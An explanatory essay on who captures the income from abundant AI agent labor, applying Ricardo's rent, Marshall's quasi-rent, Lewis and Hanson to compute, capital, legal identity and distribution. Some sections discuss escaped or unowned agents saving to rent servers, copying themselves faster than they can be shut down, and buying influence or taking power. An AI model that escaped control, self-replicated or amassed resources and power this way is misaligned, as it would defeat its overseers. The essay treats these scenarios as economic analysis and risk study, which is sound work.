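# Who captures the returns when AI labor is abundant: AI agents or the owners of compute, capital, legal identity and distribution

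## What is a rent, and why would it matter who owns the things an AI agent needs?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, including buying and selling. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and place trades. Because an agent is software, anyone who has a good one can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, so the labor of AI agents may become very plentiful. The income from that labor could go to the agents, to the customers who buy their work, or to the people and companies that own what the agents need to work. Economists have studied a similar division of income since the early nineteenth century, when the question concerned farm labor and the land it needed, and their vocabulary fits AI agents fairly well.

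### Complements and marginal product

Two things are complements when each is worth more alongside the other. Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, uses the example of hammers and hands. A third hammer adds less than the first two did, because people have only two hands. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of something, while everything else stays the same, its marginal product. In a competitive market, a unit earns roughly its marginal product, because a buyer who paid more would lose money on it and a buyer who offered less would lose it to a rival. So as hammers become more plentiful, their price falls and the price of hands rises, however useful hammers are overall.

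An AI agent needs complements, such as a processor to run on and an account to receive its payments. If the number of agents grows and the number of processors does not, processors become scarce relative to agents, and their owners can capture more of the returns.

But owning a complement does not guarantee a high income. Trammell and Patel imagine a few people who own all the oases in a desert and sell the water at a high price. An owner who digs a new oasis raises his own income and slightly lowers the price for everyone. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls proportionally more, so together they earn less than when they started and the benefit goes to the people who use the water.

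Trammell and Patel expect that once machines can do everything human workers do, they will stay useful as they multiply, and nearly all income will go to their owners. That forecast concerns the split between human wages and capital as a whole, whereas the question about AI agents is how capital's share is divided between the software doing the work and the hardware, money, legal standing and customer access it needs.

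### Ricardo's farmland

The economist David Ricardo gave the classic treatment of scarce complements in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He defined rent as what a landlord receives for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". He excluded payment for barns, drains and fences, which everyday speech also calls rent, because it is a return on invested capital.

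In a newly settled country with more fertile land than people can cultivate, nobody pays rent, because an equally good field is available for free. Ricardo supposed three grades of land which, for the same outlay, yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn after feeding the laborers (a quarter is an old measure of eight bushels). While the best land suffices, the farmer keeps all 100. Once the population grows enough to need the second grade, the owner of the best land can charge 10 quarters in rent, since a farmer who pays it keeps 90, the same as on free second-grade land. When the third grade comes into use, the rent on the best land rises to 20 and the owner of second-grade land can charge 10.

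| Land in use | Rent on the best land | Rent on the second grade | Rent on the third grade | What a farmer keeps on any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 0 | not in use | not in use | 100 |
| Best and second | 10 | 0 | not in use | 90 |
| All three | 20 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

The farmer on the best land works as well and harvests as much as before, but he keeps 80 quarters instead of 100 because he can no longer get equally good land for free. Ricardo added that the 10 or 20 quarters are rent no matter who does the farming. A farmer who owns his field collects them too, but as its owner.

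Ricardo argued that "a rent is paid because corn is high", not the other way round. The price of corn has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, which pays no rent. If every landlord gave up his rent, bread would cost the same and some farmers would be richer.

The laborer does worse than either. In the book's chapter on wages, Ricardo wrote that labor is expensive when scarce and cheap when plentiful. He thought wages tend toward a "natural price", the wage that lets workers subsist and raise enough children to replace themselves. When pay rises above that level, families grow, which increases the number of laborers and brings pay back down. Feeding the larger population also requires farming poorer land, which raises rents. Ricardo's example is a laborer who earns £24 a year when corn costs £4 a quarter, enough for six quarters. When corn reaches £5, he earns about £25,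 enough for five. His higher wage buys less food, while the landlord receives more corn and can buy more with each quarter of it.

Ricardo did not think this had to happen everywhere. In new settlements with plenty of fertile land, capital can grow faster than the population, and wages may then stay above their natural price indefinitely. How laborers fare depends on whether their number grows faster than the capital they work with. Ricardo cited an estimate that a human population needs twenty-five years to double even in good conditions, whereas software can be copied in far less time.

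A generation later, Mill wrote in *On Rent* (1848) that production needs the landlord's agreement as well as the laborer's and the capitalist's, and that the landlord's share of the produce is the price of that agreement. He noted that the landlord has this exclusive power "by the arrangements of society". This also applies to AI agents, since some of what they need is scarce only because of rules people have made.

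### Quasi-rent and elastic supply

Unlike processors, land can't be manufactured. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall illustrated why a fixed supply matters by imagining a shower of a few thousand meteoric stones, harder than diamonds and able to cut anything. If the stones never wear out and no search can find more, their owners' income is a rent in the strictest sense, because it depends only on how many stones there are and how much people want their services.

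Marshall then supposed instead that the stones were brittle and that anyone could quickly fetch more from an inexhaustible store at a nearly uniform cost. A slight rise in price would then bring many new stones onto the market, so an owner would earn only ordinary interest on what a stone costs to obtain. Supply that expands a lot when the price rises a little is called elastic. In an intermediate case, new stones arrive slowly, so a jump in demand lets owners charge well above cost until supply catches up.

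Marshall called that kind of temporary income quasi-rent. In *On Rent* (1893), he argued that the distinction between rent and interest depends mostly on the length of time considered, and that a short period in one industry may be a long one in another.

In current usage, a rent is income an owner receives above what is needed to keep an asset in use, because the asset is scarce. A quasi-rent is a rent that lasts only until competitors catch up or supply expands. Suppose a company earns $3 an hour from a processor that costs $2 an hour in power, upkeep and eventual replacement. The extra dollar is a quasi-rent if rivals will have installed more processors by next year. If a shortage of grid connections permanently prevents them from doing so, it is closer to a landlord's rent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) lists land, location, energy connections, human attention and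 specialized compute as things whose supply may stay fixed or adjust slowly while AI output gets cheaper. The speed of adjustment varies widely, since chip factories can be built over several years but human attention can't be manufactured.

### Owned and unowned agents

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a human sponsor normally supplies an AI agent's accounts, compute and means of payment, and can stop the agent by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. The agent's earnings legally belong to its owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, tests this with a hypothetical company, Parent, Inc., whose software looks for gaps between existing patents and markets licenses to fill them. Under a general instruction to generate profit, the software starts a venture that nobody at Parent asked for. Fagan argues that whether the software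 is still a tool or has become something like an employee hardly affects who gets the money, because Parent will require it to hand over its profits either way.

An unowned agent acts for no legal owner, for instance because it escaped or was abandoned. Fagan's example is modest: a program that collects news articles, emails them to subscribers and handles the payments. If every record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep going out. But an unowned agent has no sponsor, so it must buy everything it uses. Qu and colleagues write down the break-even condition it has to meet over any given period:

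*expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts*

An agent that earns less than it spends can keep running for months if it has an owner willing to cover the losses, but without an owner it stops when its reserves run out.

An agent that pays its own costs can still have an owner. Qu and colleagues describe an agent with two wallets. It uses one for its running costs and, once the balance passes a threshold, sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with its developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than fully independent agents. Under such an arrangement, the developer receives part of the agent's income, much as a landlord collects rent from a tenant.

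Whoever owns the agent, it needs four kinds of asset:

- Compute is the processing capacity, mostly on the chips called GPUs, without which the agent does not run.
- Capital and bank accounts let it receive money, pay bills that fall due before its revenue arrives, and survive a bad month.
- Legal identity lets it sign contracts, own property and sue, and gets it past the identity checks that many services impose.
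- Distribution channels are the marketplaces, app stores, platforms and reputations through which it reaches customers.

Having one of these things does not make up for lacking another. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money still stops when somebody shuts down the only server it runs on.

The four assets are also scarce for different reasons. Manufacturers can make more GPUs, given time. A legislature could create legal identities for AI agents at almost no cost. A good reputation requires a record of past sales. A rent on one of these assets could therefore last much longer than a rent on another.

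### The legal version and the economic version

People may expect AI agents to end up with little or nothing for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

In the legal version of the argument, agents receive nothing because they cannot own anything. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* says that AI systems are property, so the companies that own them also own their labor, sell it, and keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that by default AI systems have neither legal rights nor legal duties, and that a contract between a human and an AI is unenforceable at best. They propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm done to them).

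On the economic version, that reform would leave agents about as poor as before, because even an agent with every right Salib and Goldstein propose would have nothing left after paying for what it needs. The model is Ricardo's farm laborer, who was legally free, could own property, and owned his wages. In Ricardo's theory, those wages still tended toward the cost of keeping him alive and working.

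Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a job that costs $20 in electricity and hardware wear, leaving $80 of gain to divide. On the legal version, whatever part of the $80 the agent wins passes to its owner. On the economic version, the agent wins none of it. Either rival agents bid the price down toward $20 and the customer keeps the gain, or hardware is so scarce that its owner can charge the agent nearly $100 to use it and keeps the gain instead.

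A statute could immediately end the legal version but not the economic one, which would fail only if agents had something to sell that competitors could not quickly match, or if they came to own some of the scarce assets themselves. Both versions can be true at once, which would leave an unowned agent with very low earnings and no legal claim to them.

Growth theory is of limited help in choosing between them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) reports that in every standard model of automation, the share of income that goes to human labor falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough, and the owners of the machines collect the rest. But these models assume the legal version by treating a machine as capital that somebody owns, so they cannot show what a machine would keep if it owned itself.

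### Why this bears on AI risk

Researchers who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals humans do not want, worry partly about what it could buy. In a scenario that Qu and colleagues describe, an agent saves enough to rent another server and start a copy of itself there. The copies persist if new ones appear faster than anyone can shut down the old ones. If a copy costs *K* dollars to set up and the agent has *s* dollars left each day after paying its bills, it must save for *K*/*s* days, which is a month if *K* is $300 and *s* is $10. As *s* falls toward zero, the wait grows without limit. An agent that exactly breaks even can keep running, but it has no earnings left over to pay for copies or to buy influence by hiring people, funding a political campaign or buying a company.

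Trammell and Patel warn that highly concentrated ownership of capital would also concentrate political and military power, and Forethought gives influence over the future as a main reason to care about income shares. Both have human owners in mind, and those owners would be richer if AI agents kept none of the income.

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have property and contract rights because trade would give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace. In one of their examples, humans give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. But if the economic version is right, an agent with full rights might earn only enough computing power to keep working, with none left for its own goals. It would then have much less to lose from a conflict than Salib and Goldstein assume.

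## Why would competition push an agent's earnings down to the cost of running it?

Suppose an AI agent rents a GPU for $2 an hour and reviews one contract an hour for $20, keeping $18. Anyone with the same software can rent another GPU and start a copy to earn the same $18. New copies have to charge a little less than $20 to win customers, and the existing agents have to match them. At $15 a contract, a copy still earns $13 an hour after rent, so more copies enter. Entry stops only when the price falls to $2, because one more copy would then run at a loss. At that price, each agent pays all its revenue to the owner of its GPU.

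Suppose also that 100 agents are working when the price is $20, and that the price must fall by $1 for customers to buy another 100 jobs an hour. Customers gain the difference between the most they would have paid for the work and what they pay.

| Agents at work | Price of a job | Each agent keeps, per hour | All agents keep, per hour | Customers' gain, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $18 | $1,800 | $50 |
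| 600 | $15 | $13 | $7,800 | $1,800 |
| 1,100 | $10 | $8 | $8,800 | $6,050 |
| 1,900 | $2 | $0 | $0 | $18,050 |

GPU owners receive $2 per machine-hour in every row. The example assumes that they can supply as many machines as anyone wants at that price, which covers only the cost of building and running them plus an ordinary return, so customers get the whole gain. If the number of GPUs were fixed, the owners could take much of that gain, but the agents would still get nothing.

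The agents would keep the most as a group, $9,025 an hour, if they stopped multiplying at 950. But a copy that joins when 1,100 are already working still earns almost $8 an hour. Its entry lowers the price by one cent, which costs the others a total of $11 an hour. Unless it cares about their income, it enters. The oasis owners in Trammell and Patel's desert dig too many oases for the same reason.

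Copying makes this adjustment quick. An agent that clears $18 in an hour can pay for nine more GPU-hours, whereas Ricardo's laborers needed decades to double their number. If demand jumps and customers value each job $5 more, every agent earns $5 an hour above its costs until enough new copies are running to bring the price back to $2. This temporary $5 is a quasi-rent. If demand drops and the price falls below $2, some agents shut down until the price recovers.

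### Peasants and copied minds

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, W. Arthur Lewis (1954) described a human version of this in poor countries with far more workers than land and machinery to employ them. He called the supply of labor unlimited when more people want work at the going wage than employers want to hire. The wage then depends on what people can earn elsewhere. A man will not leave the family farm for a factory that pays less than the farm provides him. Lewis observed that factories usually had to pay at least 30 percent more than that, partly because towns are expensive and factory life is regimented. But as long as surplus workers remain, a factory owner can expand without raising pay, and nearly all the benefit of new machinery goes into profits.

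Lewis mostly had employers hiring workers in mind, but he said it makes no difference if peasants rent the capital instead. Because there isn't enough capital for every peasant, only some will get any, and they will have to pay "a price which leaves them only subsistence earnings". An agent renting a GPU is in much the same position.

An AI agent is worse off than the worker in Lewis's model in one respect, because it has no farm to go back to. The worker can refuse a wage lower than his share of the family harvest, but the agent's only alternative to working is not running. The cost of running it is therefore the only floor under its pay. Lewis also expected the surplus of workers to run out eventually, after which wages rise with productivity, according to the United Nations (2008) summary of his model. The surplus of agents doesn't run out, because the software can be copied for each additional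 job.

Forty years later, the economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to minds that can be copied. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of individual human brains that behave just as the original people would. In his example, somebody offers to pay for a copy of an upload who is a contract lawyer. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the money for its own computer and body and repay the loan from its wages.

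Hanson pointed out that it hardly matters if most uploads refuse, because the few who accept can keep copying themselves until the wage reaches the lowest level any of them will work for. Many of the original contract lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of contract lawyers rose, and a large fraction of those working would be copies of one person.

Uploads are people who want some standard of living, and Hanson expected competition to select against those who wanted a high one. Investors would prefer to lend to the capable candidates who would work for the least, and over many rounds of copying, uploads would give up spending that did not make them more productive. An AI agent may not want a standard of living to begin with. If an agent wants to save $1 an hour for a goal of its own, it has to charge $3 for an hour of work that copies without savings goals sell for $2, so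 nobody hires it.

In Hanson's scenario, if a large part of the uploads' wages went to repaying loans, ordinary people who owned shares in the lenders could stop working and still get richer. Their income would come from what they owned, and their ability to earn wages would have fallen.

### What has to hold

The $20 example holds only if the copies are identical, anyone can start one, costs rise in proportion to output, and every agent rents compute on the same terms.

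An agent that is more productive than its competitors can earn more than it costs to run until rivals match or copy it. If each job pays $2 and a GPU costs $2 an hour, an agent that finishes two jobs an hour makes a profit of $2 an hour. An agent that takes two hours to finish a job loses $1 an hour.

Restricting entry keeps the price up. If only 1,100 copies exist, the job sells for $10 and each copy clears $8. Hanson allowed that a family of uploads copied from the same person might restrict entry by centralizing decisions about how many copies to make, and might charge well above cost to recover the expense of training. But whoever controls the copying can take the $8. A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run it) to itself could charge each copy a license fee of $8 an hour, again leaving the copies with nothing.

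Training adds little to an agent's price when many copies share the cost. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive competitors into the market. If training an agent to review contracts costs $100,000 and each copy works 2,000 hours, a single copy would have to earn $50 an hour to cover the training. With 1,000 copies, each would have to earn five cents an hour. This money repays whoever funded the training, so the agent doesn't keep it.

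The third condition is that doing twice as many jobs costs twice as much. Suppose instead that a large operator can do a job for $1.20, perhaps by serving many customers at once on the same machines. It can charge just under $2, keep almost 80 cents a job and leave the single-GPU agents without work. That profit comes from the size of the operation, so a lone agent can't earn it.

Costs can also rise as the whole economy grows. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, illustrates this with a standard formula for an economy's output:

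*Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ*

*L* is the amount of labor, including AI labor, *K* is the amount of capital, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly output responds to labor and capital. The wage is the marginal product of labor, *a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ*. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.4, and AI multiplies the labor force by 1,000. If capital stays the same, the wage falls to about one-sixteenth of its old level. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage does not change. But if output also depends on a fixed amount of land, so that *b* is only 0.3, the wage falls by half even when capital grows 1,000-fold.

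Barnett expects better technology, the *A* in the formula, to hold up human wages for many years because it can improve faster than labor multiplies. He doesn't expect this to last forever, because technology has physical limits. He puts the chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Better technology is much less likely to hold up the wages of an agent that anyone can copy, since any wage above its running cost gives people a reason to start more copies.

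The last condition, equal rental terms, is probably the least realistic. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, reports that in 2024 the major cloud providers rented out Nvidia's H100 GPU for $2 to $5 an hour on demand, but for closer to $1.50 under multi-year contracts. If enough agents work under long contracts, they can push the price of the job down to $1.50, and anyone paying the on-demand rate of $2 loses 50 cents on each job. Providers normally sign multi-year contracts only with customers they can identify and can sue for nonpayment, so an unowned agent is likely to pay the higher on-demand rate.

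### Compute-anchored wages

People sometimes argue that since an agent costs nothing to copy, the supply of labor becomes infinite at a price of zero, and wages for the same work go to zero too. Zhu objects that only the file is free to copy. Running it takes compute, which somebody has to build and power. On this view an agent is a technology that turns compute into labor, and the price of the labor depends on the market for compute. Zhu derives a ceiling on human pay, the compute-anchored wage:

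*W_H ≤ λ · k · r_c*

- *W_H* is the hourly wage of a human on tasks that an agent could do instead.
- *λ* (lambda) is the number of hours of agent work that match one hour of human work. Above 1, the human is more productive per hour.
- *k* is the amount of compute, in GPU-hours, that one hour of agent work uses.
- *r_c* is the price of renting one GPU for an hour.

If a human does in one hour what an agent does in two, *λ* is 2. If the agent needs one GPU, which rents for $2 an hour, *k* is 1 and *r_c* is $2. The ceiling on the human's wage is then 2 × 1 × $2 = $4 an hour. An employer who had to pay the human $5 would buy the same work from agents for $4 instead. At $3 the employer would use only humans, and at exactly $4 the employer could use either. The formula does not include the number of people looking for work, and Zhu concludes that the market for compute now sets the price of this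 kind of work.

The agent's equivalent of a wage is *k · r_c*, which is $2 here, and all of it pays for the GPU. This amount doesn't depend on *λ*, so when agents generally improve relative to humans, the human ceiling falls but agents earn no more. A fall in *k* doesn't help them either, because if better software halves the compute a job needs, competition halves the job's price too. Zhu notes that with steady improvement and constant GPU prices, the human ceiling would eventually approach zero.

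Zhu's dollar figures are illustrative, ranging from five cents an hour for a simple task that a small model can do to $10 an hour for work that needs a leading model at high GPU prices. They use GPU prices from 2024 and 2025, and Zhu picks *λ* from a plausible range without measuring it. The argument for the ceiling is more reliable than the figures because it assumes only that employers buy the cheaper of two equivalent services.

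It is weaker when humans and agents are not equivalent. Zhu has a more general formula for that case, in which the human wage relative to the agent's depends on how scarce human work is relative to agent work:

*W_H / (k · r_c) = (α/β) · (L_H / L_A)^(−1/σ)*

*L_H* and *L_A* are the hours of human and agent work, *α* and *β* are their weights in production, and *σ* (sigma) measures how easily one replaces the other. With equal weights, a *σ* of 2 and 100 hours of agent work for every human hour, the agent still earns $2 and the human earns ten times as much, or $20. Being hard to replace helps a human because the number of humans is limited, whereas a type of agent that anyone can copy never becomes scarce.

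Some of the $2 may go to AI developers rather than to the owners of data centers, because Zhu's definition of compute includes the model's weights as well as the hardware. The owner of the weights may charge for their use on top of the cost of the GPU.

### A whole economy that runs on compute

Zhu's ceiling applies to one kind of task at a time. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a related result for an entire economy, assuming that computers can do every kind of work given enough compute and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work such as energy production, without which growth eventually stalls, from supplementary work such as hospitality, which can stay the same size while everything else expands. He shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

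In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

*Y = A · (Q + H)*

*Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute needed to replicate all human workers, and *A* (different from Barnett's *A*) is the output from one unit of compute. A person's wage equals *A* times the compute needed to replicate their work. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes three units of compute, and each unit could produce $5 worth of something else, the accountant earns $15. Restrepo calls this the opportunity cost of compute, meaning the value of what the same compute could have produced elsewhere. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

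Labor's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which approaches zero as compute, *Q*, grows and nearly all income goes to compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ at peak. If replicating a worker takes as much compute as a brain performs, *H* for eight billion people is 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, and compute would have to grow 80,000-fold before labor's share fell to half. At one doubling a year, that would take about sixteen years.

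In Restrepo's model, total human wages end up at least as high as before AI, because a group of workers could always produce as they used to. He adds that this argument fails if production needs some other scarce resource, since the group would then have to compete with the AI economy for it. Barnett bases his pessimism on that case.

Restrepo's result for the agents is the same as in the $20 example. The price of a unit of compute converges to *A*, the full amount that unit produces, so nothing is left for the software running on it. The model cannot show whether compute owners earn a rent, because it assumes that compute grows and leaves out the decision about whether another data center is worth its cost. Owners could receive nearly all income and still spend much of it on replacing and adding machines. The GPU owners in the example are in that position, since they collect all of the agents'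 revenue but make only an ordinary return.

### Does it matter if agents stay poor?

The low earnings of AI agents matter to a dispute over whether humans would keep control of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper co-written by the computer scientist David Duvenaud, argued that people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over work, culture and government, without any AI seizing power. Tom Davidson responded in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the humans who own capital. If they do earn wages, he argued, those may fall to subsistence because people can quickly make more compute, and human income from capital would then be much larger than AI wages. He added that if AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent.

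A commenter replied that the point about subsistence would also imply that monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, since humans would reproduce until they were poor. Humans did live near subsistence for most of their history, but they still displaced many other species.

Davidson answered that poverty matters because an AI that spends its entire wage on compute has no savings, and so no influence on what the economy produces. If only humans have money to spare, companies will build chips to the extent that this helps make things humans want. He added that an economy with human owners would provide for humans, whereas the human economy never provided monkeys with goods and services.

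The $20 example partly supports him. The 1,900 agents create a lot of demand for GPUs by buying 1,900 GPU-hours every hour. But they use those hours to do their customers' jobs, so their demand would disappear if the customers stopped paying. Unlike a peasant at subsistence, who eats what he earns, an agent at break-even consumes nothing for itself unless it can use some of its paid hours for something other than the job.

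The commenter's better objection was that the same argument would show that companies never grow. Competition pushes their revenue toward their expenses too, yet some earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size or their network of users. Davidson conceded that wages probably wouldn't be exactly at the limit, though he thought they might come close. The remaining disagreement is about how often an agent can earn a surplus and keep it, and neither of them gave evidence on that.

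History partly supports the worry that owners can lose out. Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats had all the land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings likewise went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. But farm laborers did not get rich at the landlords' expense. In Lewis's account of industrialization, nearly all savings come from profits and rents, because wage earners save very little, so new wealth accumulates with the owners of factories. The aristocrats' experience suggests that the owners of one scarce asset can lose ground to the owners of another. Another commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that Charles I and Louis XVI lost their powers in violent revolutions. Low earnings limit what an agent can buy, but they do not by themselves prevent it from gaining power by force or persuasion.

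### An escaped agent has to pay for hosting

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that might escape their developers and spread across the internet. In one forum discussion, a skeptic argued that to stay online, such a system would have to outbid everyone else who wants servers to run AI. Its competitors would include legitimate companies, criminals and governments, many of them with more money and better models.

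The argument is that an agent's earnings depend on how capable it is relative to its competitors. In 2011, a language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could have made its operator rich, because nobody else had anything similar. A business built on it today would lose to competitors using newer models. Another participant answered that future models will be much cheaper to run. But they will be cheaper for everyone, so the price of the work will fall along with the cost.

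In the $20 example, suppose the escaped agent needs a full GPU-hour for each job, while newer models need half of one. Competition among the newer models brings the price of the job down to $1, so the escaped agent pays $2 for compute and earns $1. Nobody has outbid it for GPUs, and it can still rent as many as it likes at $2 an hour. If GPUs were in short supply, the owners of the newer models could also bid up the rent, and the escaped agent would fall further behind.

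Barnett points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on. Under this principle, even a weak producer can find work, because there is some task at which it gives up less than others would. The principle also assumes that each party has some resources of its own, as a person has a body and time. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if an AI gets more output from each unit of capital than humans do, it could price them out of the market for capital and leave them with whatever they can earn with their bare hands. An agent that owns no hardware lacks even that fallback, because it cannot work without a rented machine.

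## When do compute owners keep the gain, and when does it go to someone else?

The $20 example assumed that GPU owners would supply as many machines as anyone wanted at $2 an hour. Suppose instead that only 100 GPUs exist and nobody can build more this year. Only 100 agents can work at a time, so customers still pay $20 for a contract review. A copy without a machine can offer an owner $3 an hour and expect to keep $17. Another copy then offers $4, and the bidding continues until a GPU costs $20 an hour.

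With unlimited GPUs, customers would have gained $18,050 an hour. With the limited supply, they gain $50, the GPU owners collect $1,800 above their costs, and the agents keep nothing, as they would have with unlimited GPUs. The remaining $16,200 is lost because most of the jobs never get done.

If 600 GPUs exist, a job and a machine-hour each cost $15. Owners collect $7,800 an hour above their costs, and customers gain $1,800 an hour. Each owner would want to add machines as long as a machine earns more than $2 an hour, so the number stays at 600 only if the owners agree not to build more or if something they can't quickly change, such as a shortage of chips or grid connections, prevents them.

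Only the part of a GPU's hourly rental price above $2 is a rent in the economist's sense.

### Better software with the same machines

GPU owners can eventually lose their rent even when the number of GPUs is limited. Suppose the number stays at 600 while better software lets each GPU do more jobs per hour. Everyone has the new software, so no agent gains an advantage from it.

| Jobs per GPU-hour | Jobs done per hour | Price of a job | A GPU earns, per hour | Owners' gain above cost, per hour | Customers' gain, per hour |
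|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | $15 | $15 | $7,800 | $1,800 |
| 2 | 1,200 | $9 | $18 | $9,600 | $7,200 |
| 3 | 1,800 | $3 | $9 | $4,200 | $16,200 |
| 4 | 2,050 | $0.50 | $2 | $0 | about $21,000 |

The first improvement benefits both customers and compute owners. Jobs get cheaper, but each machine does twice as many and earns more. By the third improvement, customers want fewer jobs than the machines can do, about 87 GPUs stand idle, and owners no longer earn any rent. The rental price could fall below $2 for a while, because an owner who has already paid for a machine will accept anything above the cost of its electricity.

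Song models this difference for a whole economy. The model has three kinds of goods: an automated good that gets steadily cheaper to make, a scarce good such as land, and a general resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. Song compares two ways compute might limit production.

In one version, compute is an ordinary input that producers combine with the general resource:

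*X = A · K^η · Z^(1−η)*

*X* is the amount of the automated good, *K* is compute, *Z* is the general resource used in production, *A* is productivity, and *η* (eta) is the share of spending on the good that goes to compute. Song sets *η* at 0.35 and holds demand at 100 units, so compute owners collect 35 cents of every dollar that people spend on the good. But as *A* rises, producers need less of the general resource to make the same 100 units, so total spending falls and the compute owners' income falls with it. Each doubling of productivity cuts the rent on compute to about a third of its previous level. In Song's simulation, the rent falls from 64.28 to less than 0.00001, even though producers use all the compute throughout. If an owner charged more, producers would switch to using a bit more of the general resource, which has become an inexpensive substitute.

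The other version has binding capacity, meaning that demand reaches the limit on output, and no substitute can get around that limit. Similarly, cheaper heating doesn't lower ticket prices at a sold-out concert hall, because the number of seats and the demand for them haven't changed, so the owner keeps the saving. In this simulation, the rent on compute rises from 445.50 to 606.53 as production costs fall.

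These simulations use an imaginary economy with 1,000 units of the general resource, and Song describes them as checks on the theorems, not forecasts. In them, the gain from owning compute depends heavily on which limit applies. A person who owns an extra 10 percent of the compute gets about 3 percentage points more of the scarce good when capacity is binding, but eventually gets no more of it when compute is an ordinary input.

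### Where the money goes when automated goods get cheaper

If compute loses its rent, the owners of other scarce things might gain it. People with more money left over after buying cheap software could spend it on land, for example, and bid up its price. Song finds that this happens only if total spending on automated goods falls, which a lower price does not ensure:

*rent on the scarce good = (β/γ) · (M − qX)*

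*M* is the economy's stock of the general resource, *q* is the cost of one automated good, and *X* is the number of automated goods people buy. *β* measures how much people value the scarce good, and *γ* measures how much they value the general resource.

Suppose people value automated goods and land equally, *M* is 1,000, and they spend 400 on automated goods. The rent on land is then 600. AI cuts the cost of automated goods to a tenth. If people then buy five times as many, their spending on them falls to 200 and the rent on land rises to 800. If they buy twenty times as many, their spending on them rises to 800 and the rent on land falls to 200.

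Whether compute owners keep the gain depends on how quickly people tire of having more of the automated good. In Song's simulations, the price of the scarce good rose by 7.131 when people tired of the automated good quickly, fell by 3.716 when they kept wanting more, and did not change in the borderline case.

The model assumes competition and a scarce good whose supply is fixed. A seller with market power could keep charging a high price even if its costs fell to zero. High land prices might lead developers to build upward. Song also notes that control of compute can bring political influence even when the compute earns no rent.

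### More machines than jobs

The table above treats the customers as the owners of the work. Garicano (2025) separates customers from owners in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI. The chapter builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which compute needs "opportunities", meaning jobs that somebody has made ready for an AI to attempt. Each opportunity has an owner and a price.

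Suppose solving a problem is worth $20 and the AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts, so an attempt is worth $16 on average. Compute owners keep the full $16 when there are more opportunities than machines, because an opportunity then costs nothing. If there are more machines than opportunities, some machines stand idle, the rental price falls to zero, and the owner of the opportunity collects the $16. An agent then gains nothing from free compute, because it has to pay $16 for the job.

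Garicano's main addition is to let people create opportunities. Creating one costs money, because somebody has to specify the job, supply the right data, verify the result and make it safe to pay for. If it costs $5, entrepreneurs keep creating opportunities until machines become scarce again. An opportunity then sells for $5 and the machine earns the other $11. If it costs $16 or more, nobody creates new opportunities and compute continues to earn nothing.

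All of this assumes the AI can finish a job alone. If machines are plentiful but every job still needs a person, perhaps to take responsibility for it, both compute and opportunities are free and all the income goes to workers. Garicano's example is radiology, where neither the hardware owners nor the software owners captured the main gain. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but demand for them and their wages have since reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to liability and the variety of real cases, which keep a person involved in each one.

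A rental price of zero probably wouldn't last. The chapter treats the number of machines as fixed, but in practice owners would stop replacing machines that earned nothing, and the glut would shrink as the old ones wore out. A shortage of opportunities could last longer if it came from a rule or from one company's control of the customers.

### Chips can be manufactured, land can't

Shortages of compute should also shrink if people can build more of it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, group compute with robots, power plants and factories as things people can accumulate. They expect chips and chipmaking equipment to be bottlenecks in the short term. They list land, space, minerals and sunlight as the things in fixed supply.

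In one of the cases Korinek and Suh study, a sudden advance lets machines do a large group of tasks for which little compute yet exists. At first, the compute that replaces one worker earns that worker's wage, so investors put all their money into compute. Once compute has replaced every worker in those tasks, its earnings fall sharply until they match those of any other investment. They add that this adjustment may take a long time. Marshall's term for the high earnings in the meantime is a quasi-rent.

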